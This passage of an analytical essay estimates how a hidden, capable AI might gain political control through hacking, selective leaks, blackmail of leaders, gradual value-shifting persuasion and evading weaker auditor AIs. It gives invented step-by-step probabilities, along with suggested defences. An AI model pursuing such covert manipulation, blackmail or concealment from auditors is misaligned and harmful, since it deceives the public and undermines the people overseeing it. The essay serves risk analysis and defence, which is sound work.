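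The argument only shows that people benefit on average from listening to others. They could still make rare but very harmful mistakes, and a single mistake about whom to trust could bring down a government. Mercier also accepts that people evolved in a very different environment, though he thinks they cope with the modern one better than one might expect.

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) objects more specifically that making chatbots useful may also give them traits that get past people's vigilance, even if nobody intends to deceive. Mercier argues that a long record of good advice is a sensible reason to trust a source. An AI could earn that trust honestly for years and then abuse it once.

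*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) applies the sceptical case to elections in democracies. Simon and Altay argue that the hardest part of mass persuasion is getting people's attention. Voters already see more political messages than they can take in, so making more achieves little. False stories spread when people want to hear them, and there have always been enough to meet that demand. The source matters too, since a blurry video from the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger.

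One experiment exposed 1.7 million persuadable American voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only minimal effects. In a separate survey, just 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, and 27% trusted it for that purpose.

Some of this evidence is out of date. When Simon and Altay wrote, AI wasn't clearly more persuasive than the best existing messages, but it has since beaten champion debaters. They also expect people to trust chatbots more as the technology improves. Their point about attention still holds, because an argument can't persuade people who don't read it. But it mainly applies to reaching millions of voters, and a hidden actor may only need to reach six judges.

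### Changing values without taking over

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace questions whether an AI with unusual aims would try to seize power. Suppose it wanted to see more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could keep quiet for years and hope to become all-powerful, or it could design an attractive logo, invent some slang and mention stripes to the people it talks to every day. The second plan is much more likely to achieve something. Grace adds that gaining 1% of the world's influence might be worth about 1% of the future on average, so an AI has no obvious reason to wait for total control.

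This kind of influence could come earlier than a takeover because it takes less ability. It should also be easier to see, since the AI would promote its values openly instead of hiding them. Grace thinks that in the worst case, people could lose most of what they care about before any AI was close to taking over.

Fashions in logos and slang are easy to change because hardly anyone has a reason to resist, whereas many people have reasons to resist changes to courts, taxes and borders. But a chatbot with a billion users could have a large effect by nudging each of them slightly. The eight-week experiment moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. If such shifts accumulated without fading, they would total six or seven points in a year. Nobody has tested whether they would, and most persuasive effects fade.

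People could also lose control of society to AI without any AI trying to take it. According to The Washington Times (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a future in which people rely on AI systems they can't understand and the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly worry that people will hand over one task after another to more competent systems and end up with little influence.

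An AI could gradually change what a country's politicians think is worth doing while the country keeps its constitution, elections and army. This doesn't count as disruption, removal, installation or lasting control, because no leader has to lose power and nobody has to give orders, so someone watching only for a seizure of power would miss it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how far extra intelligence helps in politics, which depends partly on skill, like chess, and partly on luck, like a lottery. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that simulates thousands of strategies and plays its opponents off against one another. This would only work well if the AI could predict how people would react.

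Forecasting contests give some evidence of how well AI can predict events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. So AI has caught up with very good humans at forecasting but isn't yet far ahead of them, whereas in parts of mathematics it is. Perhaps some political events are too random for anyone to predict much better, or perhaps the bots have only just reached this level and will keep improving.

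Choosing a leak also requires conditional forecasts, such as whether a coalition partner would leave if a certain recording came out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI now equals or beats the best humans on standard forecasting questions, but lists "if this, then what?" questions among the remaining challenges.

People also disagree about how fast societies adapt. An AI can learn from thousands of conversations in a day and a parliament may take years to pass a law, but people can become suspicious overnight. However, a politician who distrusts a very capable AI may lose to a rival who trusts it. Mercier notes that people with real evidence of wrongdoing by their bosses often say nothing, out of fear. An AI operation inside a powerful organisation could therefore last longer than one run by outsiders.

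Control also depends on who carries out orders, since human soldiers and officials can refuse to obey a ruler who seems to be a puppet. Forethought argues that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so an AI might only need to hack or secretly influence part of an automated army. Sceptics mostly describe today's institutions, while the most alarming scenarios describe automated ones, so both could be right.

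Finally, other AI systems might defend people. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI fact-checkers will point out manipulation, including by other AIs. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second AI that oversees a user's conversation with the first and leaves the user free to decide. Its literature review found few proposals for countermeasures of any kind. Hackenburg and colleagues expect websites and messaging services to tighten identity checks as AI becomes more powerful, which would make it harder for an AI to reach people.

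A defending AI would need both a motive and an opportunity to speak up. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that AIs with different goals might still cooperate, and that a politician who hears two AIs disagree may just pick a favourite. In Kastner's scenario, the rival companies' AIs audit OpenBrain's AIs but find nothing because the auditors are weaker. Selective disclosure would be particularly hard to catch, because an AI fact-checker can't see the emails the leaker withheld.

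### An invented forecast over the six steps

The probabilities in this table are invented. They are for one attempt by a capable AI that has no army and starts outside government, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having worked.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far | What the evidence says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain material | 0.8 | 0.8 | One hacker using AI broke into at least 14 of 42 political targets |
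| Select what matters | 0.5 | 0.4 | No direct test in politics |
| Get it believed and reported | 0.3 | 0.12 | Two of ten rated influence operations reached mainstream media or politicians |
| Force a removal | 0.2 | 0.024 | Three of nine famous leaks led to a removal, and ordinary leaks do worse |
| Install a successor | 0.1 | 0.0024 | The United States managed it in 39% of covert attempts, with a superpower's resources |
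| Keep control | 0.3 | 0.00072 | Installed governments moved no closer to US policy |

The final figure is about one in 1,400. If the AI were perfect at the first three steps, it would rise to

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006,

or about eight times as much. The chance of removing the leader would rise from 2.4% to 20%. An AI that had mastered stealing, selecting and publicising secrets could therefore be a serious danger to leaders while having less than a 1% chance of lasting control.

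The evidence supports some of these inputs much better than others. At the hacker's success rate of one in three, an attacker who tried four similar targets would have about an 80% chance of getting into at least one. However, nothing that hacker took seems to have hurt a party leader. The famous leaks and the American operations suggest rough upper limits for removal and installation. An AI without a superpower's money and weapons should do worse than the United States did, unless it is far better at politics.

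Very little evidence constrains the last input. With 0.03 instead of 0.3, the result would fall to 0.00007, and with 0.9 it would rise to about 0.002. The evidence on installed governments suggests that sponsors get little obedience from them, but those sponsors couldn't advise their proxies around the clock, as an AI could.

The table also leaves out blackmail. Suppose the AI has the same 0.8 chance of obtaining material, a 0.1 chance of finding something serious enough, a 0.2 chance that the leader gives in and a 0.1 chance that the leader goes on obeying for years. That gives

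0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0016,

which is more than twice the chance of the six-step route. These inputs are just as invented, but they show that a forecast can go badly wrong by leaving out a shorter route.

### Skill, defence and repeated attempts

An AI that was perfect at the first three steps would probably be better at the others too, because it could choose countries where the leader's allies were already looking for a way out. Doubling its chances at the last three steps would give 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 4.8%. If defenders instead halved the original chances, the result would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.075%. That is almost the same as the original forecast, so the defenders would have offset the AI's perfect hacking and publicity without stopping any leaks.

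Halving the probability of any one step halves the probability of the final result, so it makes sense to start with the step where this is easiest. Protecting every politician's phone is very difficult. It may be easier to require courts or parliaments to wait a few weeks before acting on leaked material, or to require investigators to look into a new leader's backers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to carry out a coup. These measures would protect the last step in particular.

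An AI could also try many times. With a 0.6% chance each time, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

With the original 0.072%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 7%. But that many attempts would mean targeting about half the countries in the world, or the same countries repeatedly. Even if one succeeded, the AI couldn't choose which country it would control.

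The attempts wouldn't be independent either, because the 0.6% is partly a guess about whether the method works at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it works, with a 6% success rate per attempt, and a 90% chance that it never works. The average is still 0.6%, but a hundred attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, because more attempts don't help if the method never works.

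Failures also warn everyone else. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the AI and ending the whole campaign. The chance that it ever succeeds is then at most

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.05) ≈ 0.11,

however many times it tries. An AI that ran its attempts at the same time could get further before anyone noticed, but it couldn't use the lessons of one in the next. Learning could work in its favour if it stayed hidden. If its chance doubled to 1.2% after the first fifty attempts, a hundred attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

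The biggest uncertainty is whether the table describes the right kind of AI. The LessWrong reader who doubted Kastner's scenario still gave a CEO more than a 50% chance of success if the CEO's AI was wildly superhuman at politics. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hidden AI would be that good, and that it would then succeed half the time. That adds 2.5 percentage points, about 35 times the table's figure of 0.072%. If the chance of such an AI is instead 0.1%, the addition is only 0.05 points. Two careful forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore reach very different totals.

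### How good forecasts of AI have been

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

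Mathematics produced the largest errors:

- In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. Most of the other forecasters had expected even less than Todd.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.
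- Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, which tests hacking, the ability an information-only actor would need first. Forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

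Some forecasts have overestimated AI's effects on society. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated revenue, but overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue. Simon and Altay quote a warning, made before the 2024 elections, of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" that didn't happen. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

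There are good reasons for this difference. A test score measures what an AI can do under fixed conditions, with no opponent making the problems harder, and developers can raise it with more computing power and better training. In politics, people have to notice a new tool, learn to use it and persuade others to act, while opponents try to stop them. Better AI also helps both sides, so even a huge improvement may barely change who wins.

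An AI could still get steadily better at politics for years with no visible result, then have sudden political effects once it can beat the people defending against it. One quiet election year with much weaker models is little evidence of when that might happen. Forecasters would also have trouble learning from experience. They can check a FrontierMath score within days, but they might never find out that a minister had been obeying a blackmailer.

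Forecasts about AI takeovers are even harder to score because a takeover would happen at most once. The AI Futures Project's guesses range from 2% to 20%. Simon and Altay report that 79% of AI researchers in Grace's survey were significantly or extremely concerned about AI manipulating public opinion, but this figure doesn't measure how likely they thought it was.

Todd's results are a good reason to raise the estimates for obtaining and selecting material, which depend mostly on the AI's own abilities. They are much weaker evidence about removal, installation and lasting control, where other people's decisions matter more. Someone who raised all six inputs because AI proved better at mathematics than expected would be assuming that political power follows from that kind of ability, which is what the two sides disagree about.
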